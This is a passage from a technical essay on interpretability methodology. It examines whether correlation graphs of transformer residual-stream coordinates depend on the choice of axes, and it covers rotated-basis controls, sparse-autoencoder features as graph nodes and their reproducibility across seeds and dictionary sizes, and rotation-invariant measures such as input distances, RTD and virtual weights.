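Cohen's d is the difference between the top and bottom tenths of coordinates by participation, measured in standard deviations, so even the largest of these effects is modest. In Gemma, only 4 of 42 layers showed a significant positive effect, and 13 showed a negative one. The number of significant layers also depends on the method for finding communities. With three other methods, the final OLMo checkpoint had 4, 8 or 12 significant layers instead of 24, and Llama had 1, 3 or 15 instead of 16. The increase during OLMo's training appeared with all four methods.

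Training creates some relationship between the graph and the Jacobian, but it may not be specific to the native axes. Suppose a block triples changes along one direction and leaves changes along other directions the same size, and activations also vary most along that direction. In random axes, units with a larger share of the direction would be amplified more and have stronger correlations. A unit's place in the graph would then be related to its amplification whatever the axes, but only after training had created the direction.

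The native axes could also matter. In Llama, for example, RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain before it enters a block, so coordinates with larger gains tend to have more influence. Rotating the activations and Jacobians together would distinguish these explanations. Fernando and Guitchounts have already computed the Jacobians, so they could do this without running the models again.

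One appendix control uses random rotations to give each layer's Jacobian its own basis, which disrupts the way successive layers fit together but doesn't change the graph. Under this control, the number of effective directions that survive from the first layer to the last rose from 7.1 to 16.5 in Llama and from 55.5 to 305 in OLMo. A rotated-basis control would instead apply the same rotation to all layers, which leaves that number unchanged, and then rebuild the graph.

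### What can an untrained model show about axes?

Fernando and Guitchounts also found that communities matched the Jacobian J as a whole, even in an untrained model. They replaced every entry of J with the average for its pair of communities, one before the block and one after it, and measured how much of J's sum of squares remained. They then did the same with random groups of the same sizes. The real communities preserved more in all 32 layers of OLMo before training, by a median of 19.2 standard deviations, the largest effect in any model they tested. They conclude that the match is partly a product of the architecture.

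This result can't be evidence of privileged axes. Independent, normally distributed initial weights don't favour any axes, so random axes would also give about 19.2 on average.

The skip connection, which carries the stream past each block unchanged, may be enough to produce the match. Before training, most of OLMo's Jacobians are close to the identity matrix because each block changes the stream only slightly. The correlations before and after a block are then nearly the same, and so are the communities. Suppose the Jacobian J is exactly the identity and 4,096 coordinates form 32 equal communities that stay the same across the block. Averaging J within communities then keeps 32/4,096, or 0.78%, of its sum of squares. Averaging within random groups, drawn separately for the two sides of the block, keeps only about 0.03%. The real communities keep about 26 times as much only because the stream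 passes through unchanged, and this holds after any rotation Q because QIQᵀ = I.

The explanation depends on how Fernando and Guitchounts drew the random groups, and their description fits more than one procedure. If they applied the same shuffle to the block's input and output coordinates, the identity part would contribute equally to both sides of the comparison, and something else must produce the effect. Repeating the test on J − I, which removes the skip connection, would show how much the blocks contribute. They use this subtraction for several other measurements.

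They recommend that studies of activation graphs include an untrained model as a baseline. That comparison shows whether training creates a pattern, but not whether the pattern depends on the axes, because both graphs use the native axes. A rotated-basis control tests for that dependence by keeping the trained weights and changing only the axes.

### How to run a rotated-basis control

The control has six steps.

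1. **Fix the analysis in advance.** Choose the threshold, the clique sizes and the definition of a hub before looking at rotated results. Run the analysis once with a fixed threshold and once with a fixed number of edges, because a graph with more edges usually has more cliques however they are arranged.
2. **Draw random rotations.** Fill a square matrix with independent normal numbers and apply a QR decomposition, correcting the signs so that every rotation is equally likely. Use the same rotation for every text. Apply it to the activations or covariances, not to the correlation matrix, which already includes division by the native standard deviations.
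3. **Recompute everything.** Calculate new correlations, find new cliques, hubs and communities, and train new probes with the same settings. A probe trained in the native axes will fail on rotated data even if the information is still there.
4. **Compare the native result with the rotated ones.** If the native axes are no different from random ones, there is a 2% chance that the native result will be higher or lower than all of 99 rotated results. Both directions matter, because meaningful coordinates can have fewer cliques than random mixtures.
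5. **Repeat without outliers.** Rescale all coordinates to equal variance across the whole dataset before rotating. Then leave out the first token, remove the outlier dimensions, and rotate only the coordinates that remain.
6. **Ablate matched directions.** Compare the native hubs with an equal number of other directions that account for as much of the activations' squared length.

The matching in the last step needs care, because random directions almost never account for as much of the activations' squared length as an outlier coordinate does. A researcher can instead use the leading principal components, calculated without subtracting the mean so that large constant values count. These account for at least as much squared length as the same number of native coordinates. Random directions chosen within a larger group of leading components account for less, and the researcher can adjust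 the size of the group until their squared length matches that of the hubs.

| Outcome | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The native result is within the rotated range | There is no sign that the result depends on the axes. It may describe the overall covariance, but not particular coordinates. |
| It is outside the range only before rescaling | The scale of a few coordinates explains the difference. |
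| It stays outside after rescaling, but not without outliers and the first token | Outlier dimensions or the first token create the pattern. |
| It is outside the range in every version | The remaining coordinates are related in a way that is specific to the native axes, which are therefore privileged in the statistical sense. |
| Ablating hubs does more harm than ablating matched directions | A high degree helps to identify directions the model relies on, beyond their size. |
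| Ablating both does similar harm | The size of the hubs' activations is enough to explain the damage. |

The procedure itself can be tested on OLMo's untrained checkpoint. Its native axes should behave like random ones, so its results should fall outside the range from random rotations only about as often as expected by chance. If they fall outside it more often, either the code has an error or some axes are already privileged at initialization.

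## Should the nodes be learned features instead of neurons?

Using learned features as nodes removes a graph's dependence on the axes but makes it depend on a dictionary, a list of directions that a researcher trains on the network's activations. Two training runs on the same data can produce dictionaries that share fewer than half of their features. Features that occur often are more reproducible, so there is better reason to think that graphs restricted to them describe the network.

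### How a sparse autoencoder supplies the nodes

The usual way to train a dictionary is with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, in *Mechanistic Permutability*, give the residual stream's lack of a privileged basis as one reason to use SAEs, along with superposition and units that respond to unrelated things. In the form that Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe, an SAE computes

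f = σ(Ex + c)

x̂ = Df + b

Here x is the activation vector, E and D are learned matrices, c and b are learned vectors, and σ is an activation function such as ReLU. Each entry of f is the activation of one learned feature. The matching column of D is that feature's direction, and D as a whole is the dictionary. The vector x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x.

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λP(f). The first term is the reconstruction error, P(f) is a penalty that grows as f becomes less sparse, and λ sets the penalty's weight. A common alternative, TopK, enforces sparsity directly by keeping only the k largest entries of f. Dictionaries usually have many more features than the residual stream has coordinates. For GPT-2's 768 coordinates, Leask and colleagues used dictionaries with 768 to 98,304 features.

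To build a graph, a researcher records f instead of x on many inputs, then correlates the entries and applies a threshold as before.

### What happens when the activations rotate

Suppose we rotate the activations from x to Qx. Replacing E with EQᵀ, D with QD and b with Qb gives an SAE for the rotated data. Its feature activations are σ(EQᵀQx + c) = σ(Ex + c), the same as before. Its reconstruction is QDf + Qb = Qx̂, and the error ‖Qx − Qx̂‖ equals ‖x − x̂‖. The penalty doesn't change either, since f is the same.

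Every dictionary for the original data therefore has a rotated counterpart with the same loss, so rotating the best original dictionary gives the best one for the rotated data. The correlations between features stay the same, and so do any cliques or holes in a graph built from them. Graphs that join features with similar directions are also unchanged, because rotation preserves the angles between the columns of D.

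In an earlier example, a Hadamard rotation turned the graph of four uncorrelated units into a square with a hole. If those units are independent sparse features and an SAE recovers their directions, the feature graph has no edges before or after the rotation, so the hole appears only in the graph whose nodes are coordinates.

This argument is exact for an existing dictionary, because one can rotate its matrices along with the activations. It is only approximate for a dictionary trained from scratch on rotated data, because researchers usually train SAEs with Adam or a variant, whose steps depend on the axes. For example, *BehaviorBox* (2025) uses AdamW to train the SAE with which it finds inputs where two language models differ. The SAE loss also has many local optima, so different training paths can end in different dictionaries.

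To measure how much the choice of axes affects the learned features, a researcher could train one SAE on rotated activations, rotate its dictionary back, and compare it with an SAE trained on the original activations. If the two agree as well as SAEs that differ only in their random seed, the choice of axes has no detectable effect.

### Graphs that researchers have built on features

Marks and colleagues introduced sparse feature circuits, small sets of learned features that account for a model's behaviour on a task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, apply the method to Gemma-2-2B and compare the results with circuits of hidden neurons. They insert an SAE after each of the model's 26 layers and write the stream as x = x̂ + e, where e is the reconstruction error. They hold e fixed, so the model's output stays the same until they set a feature's activation to zero.

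For each of six tasks, such as addition and multiple-choice science questions, they scored every node's effect on each of 1,000 examples. Each example's circuit contained the top-scoring 10% of nodes, and the task's circuit contained the nodes that appeared in at least half of the example circuits.

| Average over six tasks | Learned features | Hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the task's circuit | 226 | 2,242 |
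| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 17.3% | 9.4% |
| Extra accuracy lost from deleting a task's own circuit rather than another task's | 28.3% | 29.7% |

The accuracy losses in the last row are percentages of the model's normal accuracy on each task. Deleting the feature circuits reduced accuracy about as much as deleting the neuron circuits, although the feature circuits had a tenth as many nodes. But the selection rule tended to produce small feature circuits. Li and Subramani took the top 10% of the model's 239,616 neurons, or about 24,000. For features, they took 10% of only those whose activation differed between an example and an altered version of it, or about 1,100 to 3,100. A comparison at equal circuit sizes would be fairer, especially since Arora and colleagues found that neuron circuits in Llama could be about as small as feature circuits.

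Addition accounts for most of the difference in the second row. Its share rose from 4% with neurons to 41% with features. On most tasks, circuits of either kind varied greatly between examples, so a single graph for a whole task leaves out much of what happens on each input. In one task, the model had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Deleting the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%, whereas deleting each example's own top features greatly reduced the probability of the correct name. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template and that different features select the name in different examples.

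A feature graph also has no node for whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. On these tasks, this error e contained 6% of the variance at the first layer and 53% at layer 22. It rotates with the stream, so it doesn't bring back any dependence on the axes.

Attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues (2025) developed at Anthropic, each describe a model's computation on a single prompt. Their nodes are mostly features from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output instead of reconstructing its input. Their edges estimate how much one feature contributes to another. The features and their contributions don't depend on the stream's axes, so the patterns of edges don't either. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) counts three-node patterns, such as forks and chains, in graphs of transcoder features.

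Correlations between features can also reveal hierarchies. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In a dictionary of 131,072 features, they found 114,762 pairs in which one feature was a more specific version of the other. One chain runs from food to potatoes to hash browns, and another from music to jazz to John Coltrane. If a text about hash browns activates all three features in its chain, a graph that joins features active on the same text contains a filled triangle. This triangle reflects the fact that hash browns are made of potatoes and potatoes are food, so it is not evidence of a three-way interaction in the model.

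Graphs with similar names can be very different. The nodes in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) are tokens, and each feature has its own graph of the tokens that occur together near its strong activations. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), the nodes are inputs, and all the inputs that share a feature form a clique. That paper also finds that its training algorithm recovers every feature only if different features don't occur together too often. This is a problem for a co-occurrence graph, because the pairs with the strongest edges are the ones an SAE is most likely to get wrong.

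### Different seeds give different nodes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one-to-one, once by the rows of E and once by the columns of D. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, 30% of features were shared, compared with 42% in a smaller dictionary for Pythia 160M. Across nine Pythia SAEs with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no partner in any of the other eight.

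At least one of the unshared features was interpretable. It responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted its activations well, yet its closest match in the other SAE was unrelated. An interpretable node can therefore be missing from a graph because of the random seed.

Edges and cliques are harder to reproduce than single features because all of their nodes must reappear. If a fraction p of the features reappear, and these are spread at random over the graph, then p² of the edges and p⁴ of the four-node cliques can reappear. The table applies these formulas to the two results above and to a GPT-2 result with a higher rate of agreement.

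| SAEs compared | Features that reappear | Edges | Triangles | 4-cliques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 features | 30% | 9% | 3% | 1% |
| Pythia 160M, about 32,000 features | 42% | 18% | 7% | 3% |
| GPT-2, about 16,000 features | 75% | 56% | 42% | 32% |

Real cliques may do better than this if they consist mainly of reproducible features. The number of cliques could also stay similar while the cliques change.

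The GPT-2 figure comes from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), in which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7. They compared only the columns of D, which is a more lenient test, and used a smaller dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries agree better. Most features in the GPT-2 experiment reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none.

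The model depends less on the unstable features. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and often responded to fragments of words. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to make up for the difference in frequency. Removing the unstable ones still had a much smaller effect on reconstruction and on the model's predictions.

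Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but the subspace they spanned did. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different runs often learn different directions within the same region of activation space. For example, suppose a concept varies evenly around a circle, and an SAE represents it with three features 120 degrees apart. Rotating all three by 60 degrees gives an equally good dictionary, so the original problem of arbitrary axes remains within that plane. Each new direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with its nearest old one, so none of them match.

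In this example, the two dictionaries give graphs of the same shape because the circle looks the same from either set of directions. A concept with uneven values, such as the seven days of the week, could give different correlations in the two dictionaries. The unstable regions can also be large. The effective rank of the unstable features, a measure of how many dimensions they spread over, was about 59% to 65% of the stream's 768 dimensions, compared with 80% to 81% for the stable features.

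More training data improves agreement. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of features strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, compared with 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at these smaller budgets, so low reconstruction error does not show that another run would produce the same nodes.

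Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the features from two runs must eventually agree as data grows if both runs have the same objective, their samples represent the same data, training gets close to the best solution, and only one dictionary is best, apart from the order of its features. The circle does not meet the last condition because every rotation of the three directions is equally good.

### Larger dictionaries change the cliques

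Dictionary size is also a choice, and it affects which features become nodes. Leask and colleagues describe a feature for base64, a way of writing data as plain text. In a larger dictionary, this feature splits into separate features for letters, digits and encoded text.

Suppose a broad feature B is active on 9% of inputs. Two other features, G and H, are active on all of those inputs, and each is also active on a separate 3% of inputs. The correlation is 0.85 between B and each of the others, and 0.72 between G and H. At a correlation threshold of 0.4, the three features form a triangle.

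A larger dictionary replaces B with three narrow features, each active on a different third of B's inputs. Each narrow feature has a correlation of 0.48 with G and with H, and a correlation slightly below zero with the other two. The graph now has three triangles, all sharing the edge G–H, but it has none at a threshold of 0.5.

A still larger dictionary might contain B as well as the three narrow features. B's correlation with each of them is then 0.56, which creates 4-cliques. But SAEs often show absorption, in which a broad feature doesn't activate on inputs that a more specific feature covers. In Paulo and Belrose's example, a feature for words that start with L may not activate on "lion" if the dictionary has a separate feature for that word. If B is active on only a third of each narrow feature's inputs, its correlation with them falls to 0.31 and those edges disappear.

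| Features in the dictionary besides G and H | Triangles at 0.4 | 4-cliques at 0.4 | Triangles at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Three narrow features | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B and three narrow features, with absorption | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B and three narrow features, without absorption | 10 | 3 | 1 |

The model and the text are the same in every row. At a threshold of 0.4, all four graphs have one component and no holes, so the Betti numbers are more stable here than the clique counts.

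Changing the dictionary size can also change the number of holes in the graph. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary has six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary may have nine features, one for each combination, because one active feature is sparser than two. Suppose an edge joins any two features that are ever active on the same input. The six-feature graph then has nine edges and four independent holes. It has no triangles, because two colours never occur together and neither do two shapes. The nine-feature graph has no edges, and therefore no holes, because only one feature is active at a time.

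Leask and colleagues tested whether real features are combinations of this kind by training a second SAE on the columns of a first SAE's dictionary. For example, a feature for Einstein decomposed into directions for scientists, Germany and famous people. They also moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some replaced existing features, while others improved the reconstruction by adding information that the smaller dictionary had missed entirely. They conclude that a larger SAE is unlikely to provide a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and recommend choosing an SAE's size to suit the task.

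### Some features do persist

Peng and colleagues dispute this conclusion. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of a few "atomic" features, that each input's features can be worked out from its vector, and that the features occur in varied enough combinations. Under these assumptions, they prove that any smaller dictionary that describes every vector exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once. They also prove that well-trained dictionaries of limited size recover the most common atomic features first, so many features in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one.

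They tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 features had a match in each of the five larger dictionaries, again with a threshold of 0.7. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of directions matched. For principal components, the axes that remove every edge from a correlation graph, the median share that matched was 1% and the maximum was 15%. Learned features therefore depend much less on the choice of data than principal components do.

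The theory also predicts that broad features lost to splitting will return in larger dictionaries. In one case, a feature in the smallest dictionary responded to at least 88% of the prefixes "ab", "ap", "as" and "ah". With 2,048 features, separate features covered the first three, and the broad feature responded to only 24% to 39% of them. In much larger dictionaries, a feature for the letter "a" again matched the full set well. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use more features at once, so some splitting may result from too strict a sparsity setting.

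This is good evidence that common features can persist when the dictionary size changes, but it comes from embedding models and may not apply to the residual stream of a model that generates text. It doesn't contradict the low agreement that Paulo and Belrose found in large dictionaries. If SAEs recover common features first, a large dictionary can contain a reproducible core and many rare features that vary between runs. The mathematical guarantee covers only a small core. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i², the number of features certain to be recovered grows as the square root of dictionary size, although Peng and colleagues' simulations recovered many more.

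Features in small dictionaries can mix concepts, as neurons do. One feature in the 4,096-feature dictionary responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* franchise, each of which activated a different feature in the largest dictionary. An edge to the mixed feature would be as ambiguous as an edge to a mixed neuron.

Matching features between layers is a separate difficulty. Balagansky and colleagues hypothesise that most features keep the same direction from one layer to the next, so reordering one layer's dictionary would align it with another's. A graph could then treat a feature as the same node at several depths, which is hard to justify for a residual coordinate. But Paulo and Belrose point out that the SAEs behind the positive results all started from the same random seed, and suspect that the results depend on this.

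### Interpretable features in untrained networks

Readable features don't prove that a model has learned anything. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and still got features with plausible automatic descriptions. One likely reason is that a random network passes on information about its input. If the word "potato" always adds the same vector to the stream, an SAE can find a potato feature whether or not the model has learned about potatoes.

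Edges between such features can come from the text in the same way. Words for food occur together in recipes, so their features may correlate in an untrained model. To attribute a clique to training, an analyst therefore needs the untrained baseline that Fernando and Guitchounts recommend, with its own SAE and the same settings. A rotated-basis control can't replace this comparison, because feature graphs pass that control by construction.

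### Directions set by the model's output

A model's own output can supply directions without a dictionary. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) studies the prediction direction, which is the unembedding row of the token the model currently scores highest. If the model is about to write "Paris", this is the row for "Paris". Rotating the residual stream also rotates the row, so the stream's component along it stays the same.

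Guda describes this direction as an anchor, not a basis. There is one such direction per prediction, and it changes with the predicted token. To describe the rest of the stream, Guda removes the component along this direction and applies principal component analysis to what remains, across a set of prompts. The resulting axes depend on the prompts but not on the original coordinates.

In 18 models, the prediction direction was about 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes of variation. Two random directions in a stream with 4,096 dimensions are typically about 89 degrees apart, so these angles, which Guda finds striking, are slightly smaller than chance would suggest. Because the prediction direction is almost perpendicular to the main axes, removing it has little effect on them, and the first few axes in Guda's analysis should be similar to ordinary principal components.

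In a causal test, Guda scrambled the stream's coordinates along the highest-variance remaining axes while the models generated text. The text diverged from the original at token 1.17 on average, compared with token 22.86 when he scrambled a random 12-dimensional subspace. High-variance directions therefore have immediate effects, but the result would probably look much the same without the anchor. A measure of how folded the arrangement of activations is provides better evidence for the anchor. Ordinary principal components reproduced about 80% of the pattern on similar prompts but only 46% on the most varied ones.

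One could build a graph from output directions by using every row of the unembedding instead of only the winning token's row. Each node would be a vocabulary token, and its activity would be the score the model gives that token. These scores do not depend on the choice of basis. However, adding the same vector to every row shifts all the scores equally, which can create correlations between tokens without changing the model's probabilities. Subtracting the average score from each token's score removes this shift. The graph would show which predictions rise and fall together, but it would omit intermediate results that affect the output only through later layers.

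### A dictionary in place of axes

Using learned features as nodes makes the graph depend on the choice of dictionary instead of the choice of axes. This is usually a good trade for the residual stream because dictionaries, unlike rotations of the stream, differ in how well and how sparsely they reconstruct activations, and researchers can measure how often each feature reappears across dictionaries. The benefit is less clear for hidden neurons, because the activation function already fixes their axes and the neurons don't change when someone trains another SAE.

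The directions of learned features are still arbitrary when many dictionaries fit equally well, as in the circle example. They then depend on the SAE's random seed instead of the stream's coordinates.

A clique or hole among features therefore needs to be tested against other dictionaries. An analyst can train several SAEs with different seeds and at least two sizes, build a graph from each with the same rules, and report how much the numbers of cliques and holes vary. To claim that a particular clique exists, the analyst also has to match its nodes between dictionaries and check that the edges recur. A method from Gerasimov and colleagues could make this easier. They pooled features from many runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. A graph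 of these features would leave out many rare ones, but its nodes would be much less likely to change with the random seed.

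## What structure can be measured without choosing axes?

An analyst can measure distances between inputs, the weights that link hidden neurons through the residual stream, or similarities between whole attention heads without choosing axes or a dictionary. Rotating the stream changes none of these, but some common preprocessing steps make the results depend on the axes again. Distances can be measured at any layer, but they describe how the layer arranges its inputs and reveal little about its parts.

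### Inputs as points

Suppose a matrix X holds a layer's activations, with one row per input and one column per unit. A neuron graph uses the columns as nodes. The alternative is to use the rows as nodes and join two inputs when the distance between their activation vectors is below a threshold. Filling in the cliques and raising the threshold gives a filtration, as before.

A rotation Q leaves this filtration unchanged:

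‖Qx − Qy‖² = (x − y)ᵀQᵀQ(x − y) = ‖x − y‖²

The filtration depends only on these distances, so every component and hole appears and vanishes at the same threshold.

A rotation Q turns X into XQᵀ. The dot products between rows don't change, because XQᵀQXᵀ = XXᵀ. Neuron graphs compare columns, and the dot products between columns change from XᵀX to QXᵀXQᵀ, which is generally a different matrix.

Suppose four inputs have activations (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, −1) and (−2, 1) on two units. They form a rectangle with sides of 4 and 2 and diagonals of 4.47, so a hole appears at a distance of 4 and vanishes at 4.47. The two units are uncorrelated, so no edge connects them. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the units a correlation of 0.6 in absolute value, enough for an edge at a threshold of 0.4, but the hole still appears and vanishes at the same distances.

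Athreya and Rosen (2025), in *HOLE*, use this approach to find the layers at which a classifier separates its classes. They track only components, so the method is equivalent to single-linkage clustering, which repeatedly merges the two closest groups. They left out holes because they had seen no case where holes helped interpret a classifier. Their default measure is cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, so a rotation doesn't change it.

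Their main test used 200 CIFAR-10 test images, 20 from each class, and a vision transformer with 96.0% accuracy on that dataset. They scored the clusters in each layer on purity, the share of images in the majority class of their cluster, and homogeneity, the share in the largest cluster of their class. Homogeneity stayed near its minimum of 0.05 through the early and middle layers, then rose to 0.77 at layer 10 and 0.87 at layer 11. The number of clusters fell from about 199 to 33.

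The classes may emerge more gradually than these figures suggest, because Athreya and Rosen choose the threshold that maximises 0.7 × purity + 0.3 × homogeneity. If each of the 200 images is its own cluster, purity is 1, homogeneity is 0.05 and the score is 0.715. A threshold with a purity of 0.8 and a homogeneity of 0.5 scores only 0.71, so the rule would select the single-image clusters instead. A middle layer that had partly grouped the classes could therefore look as if it had not grouped them at all.

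Athreya and Rosen also stored the model's weights in 8 bits. Accuracy fell by only two percentage points, while homogeneity fell from 0.71 to 0.61 at layer 10 and from 0.85 to 0.80 at layer 11. They interpret this as damage that accuracy doesn't reveal. However, their two analyses give different homogeneity values for layer 10 of the original model, 0.77 and 0.71, so drops of 0.05 to 0.10 are weak evidence of such damage.

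### Comparing two sets of activations

Barannikov and colleagues' representation topology divergence (RTD) compares how two layers or models arrange the same inputs. It uses only the pairwise distances between the inputs' activations within each layer or model, so the two sets of activations can have different axes and different numbers of units.

A simplified version, RTD-lite, compares only connected components. Suppose the distances between inputs A, B and C are A–B 1, B–C 2 and A–C 3 in one layer, and A–B 3, B–C 2 and A–C 1 in another. In each layer, the shortest tree joining all three inputs has length 3. Taking the smaller of the two distances for each pair gives A–B 1, B–C 2 and A–C 1, and the shortest tree then has length 2. The divergence is 3 − 2 = 1, because A is closest to B in the first layer and to C in the second. Identical distances would give zero. The full version also compares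 when holes form and fill in.

In their survey, Ballester and colleagues report that RTD between activations fell during training as the network approached its final state. They also report that RTD between trained models correlated well with how often the models' predictions disagreed, but they call for more experiments on this relationship.

In *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity*, Wang and Hu (2026) identify several weaknesses in RTD. It has no upper limit and depends on the number of inputs, so scores from different experiments are hard to compare. A few pairs of inputs can account for much of the score. The divergence from one set to another can differ greatly from the reverse, so researchers usually average the two. In one test, they compared a single cluster of 300 points with versions split into 2 to 12 clusters, and RTD-lite moved in the wrong direction as the number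 of clusters increased.

Wang and Hu propose comparing the order in which inputs merge instead of the distances at which they merge, which gives a rank correlation between −1 and 1. They applied it to 17 language models, using the sixth layer's activations at the last token of 1,000 question–answer pairs. CKA, a standard geometric measure, gave most pairs of models outside the Llama family a similarity above 0.8, while the new scores were more spread out. The new scores also showed that a distilled DeepSeek model was close to the Qwen family, which its parent came from, and CKA did not. But Wang and Hu chose the sixth layer because it distinguished the models best, so the result may be less clear at other layers.

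### Preprocessing can bring the axes back

Before comparing the language models, Wang and Hu standardised the activations "across the feature dimension". If this means dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation over the inputs, the scores depend on the choice of axes.

The rectangle's two coordinates have standard deviations of 2 and 1, so standardising them gives a square with sides of 2 and diagonals of 2.83. The hole lasts from 2 to 2.83. After a 45-degree rotation, both coordinates have a standard deviation of 1.58, so standardising them shrinks the rectangle without changing its proportions, and the hole lasts from 2.53 to 2.83. After standardising, the same inputs have a hole that lasts 0.83 in one set of axes and 0.30 in the other.

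| Step before computing distances | Can the result depend on the axes? |
|---|---|
| Subtract the average activation vector | No |
| Divide each vector by its length | No |
| Remove the leading principal components | No |
| Divide each coordinate by its standard deviation | Yes |
| Keep only the coordinates that vary most | Yes |
| Record only whether each unit is positive | Yes |

Liu and colleagues use the last step for hidden ReLU neurons, where the axes are already fixed. In this setting, the step also has an advantage over Euclidean distances. A ReLU neuron can be rescaled without changing the network's output. This rescaling preserves the neuron's on–off pattern but changes the Euclidean distances, and a large enough scale factor makes them depend almost entirely on that neuron.

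Analysts standardise coordinates because a few with large variance can dominate the distances between points. If one of 1,280 coordinates has a standard deviation of 100 and the others have a standard deviation of 1, it contributes 10,000/11,279, or about 89%, of the average squared distance. The points then lie close to a line, and any hole in the remaining coordinates is hard to detect.

A coordinate with the same large value in every activation vector doesn't affect Euclidean distance, but it can shrink cosine distance to nearly zero. Two perpendicular vectors of length 10 have a cosine distance of 1. Adding a coordinate equal to 100 to both reduces it to about 0.01. Subtracting the average activation vector first removes the constant, and the resulting cosine distance still doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

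HOLE also offers Mahalanobis distance, which divides out the variance along every direction so that none dominates. It doesn't depend on the choice of axes, but it needs many more inputs than dimensions. With 200 images and a stream of 768 dimensions, the images' covariance matrix has no ordinary inverse. If the pseudoinverse, the usual substitute, is used and the 200 vectors are linearly independent, every pair of images is the same distance apart and all structure disappears. Removing one or two leading principal components is safer for small samples.

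### Hidden neurons linked through the stream

Distances between inputs don't show which parts of the network interact. To find these interactions, an analyst can keep the hidden neurons as nodes, since the activation function fixes their axes, and eliminate the residual coordinates between them.

Let V₁ be the matrix one MLP uses to write to the stream and W₂ the matrix a later MLP uses to read from it. Column j of V₁ is what neuron j adds to the stream when its activation is 1, and row i of W₂ contains neuron i's input weights. The product W₂V₁ gives the direct weight from every earlier neuron to every later one. Rotating the stream by Q changes V₁ to QV₁ and W₂ to W₂Qᵀ, but their product stays the same because (W₂Qᵀ)(QV₁) = W₂V₁. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (Anthropic, 2021) calls these products virtual weights.

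Motif counts can depend on the choice of axes. Suppose two earlier neurons write (1, 1) and (1, −1) to a stream with two coordinates, and two later neurons read from it with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). In a graph that includes the coordinates as nodes, each earlier neuron links to both coordinates, and each coordinate links to both later neurons. These eight links form four diamonds, one for each pair of an earlier and a later neuron. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees leaves four links and no diamonds.

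The virtual weights are the same in both cases. Each earlier neuron has a virtual weight of 2 to the later neuron that reads the direction it writes. Its weight to the other later neuron is 0 because its effects through the two coordinates cancel, so two of the original diamonds carried no net signal.

Normalisation complicates the calculation. Before multiplying, the analyst has to include the learned gains in W₂, along with the mean subtraction if the model uses LayerNorm. RMSNorm and LayerNorm also divide by a number that depends on the input. At a given token, this number is the same for every weight into a given layer, so dividing by it preserves their ranking, but it can change the relative strength of weights into different layers.

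The product also omits every indirect route. An attention head can copy a neuron's contribution to another token, with a strength that depends on the text. For a head that reads values with a matrix A and writes with a matrix B, the corresponding weight is W₂BAV₁ times the attention weight, and Q cancels there too. Effects that pass through an intermediate MLP are nonlinear, so no fixed matrix describes them. Arora and colleagues' influence graphs avoid some of these omissions by calculating effects for particular inputs.

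Weights through the stream also need a null model. Llama 3.1 8B has about 206 million pairs of neurons between any two layers, and its stream has 4,096 dimensions. If the directions that neurons write and read were random, the cosine between a write direction and a read direction would have a standard deviation of 1/64, and about 13,000 pairs would have cosines more than four standard deviations from zero. These chance edges would not be independent, because neurons that read similar directions tend to have the same strongest sources.

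Rotating the basis leaves these graphs unchanged, so a rotated-basis control can't test them. A more useful control rotates the earlier neurons' write directions (V₁) but not the later neurons' read directions (W₂). This preserves the angles within each set and destroys only the alignment between the two sets. If the real graph has many more cliques or motifs than the graphs from these mismatched rotations, training has probably aligned particular write directions with particular read directions.

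### Attention heads as nodes

An attention head is a larger unit with fixed boundaries, because the network's weights can't absorb a rotation that mixes heads. In *Looking Inside LLMs*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) build graphs with heads as nodes and ask whether they are small worlds, meaning that a node's neighbours tend to be joined to one another and paths between distant nodes are short. Neuroscientists have linked stronger small-world structure in brain networks to higher intelligence.

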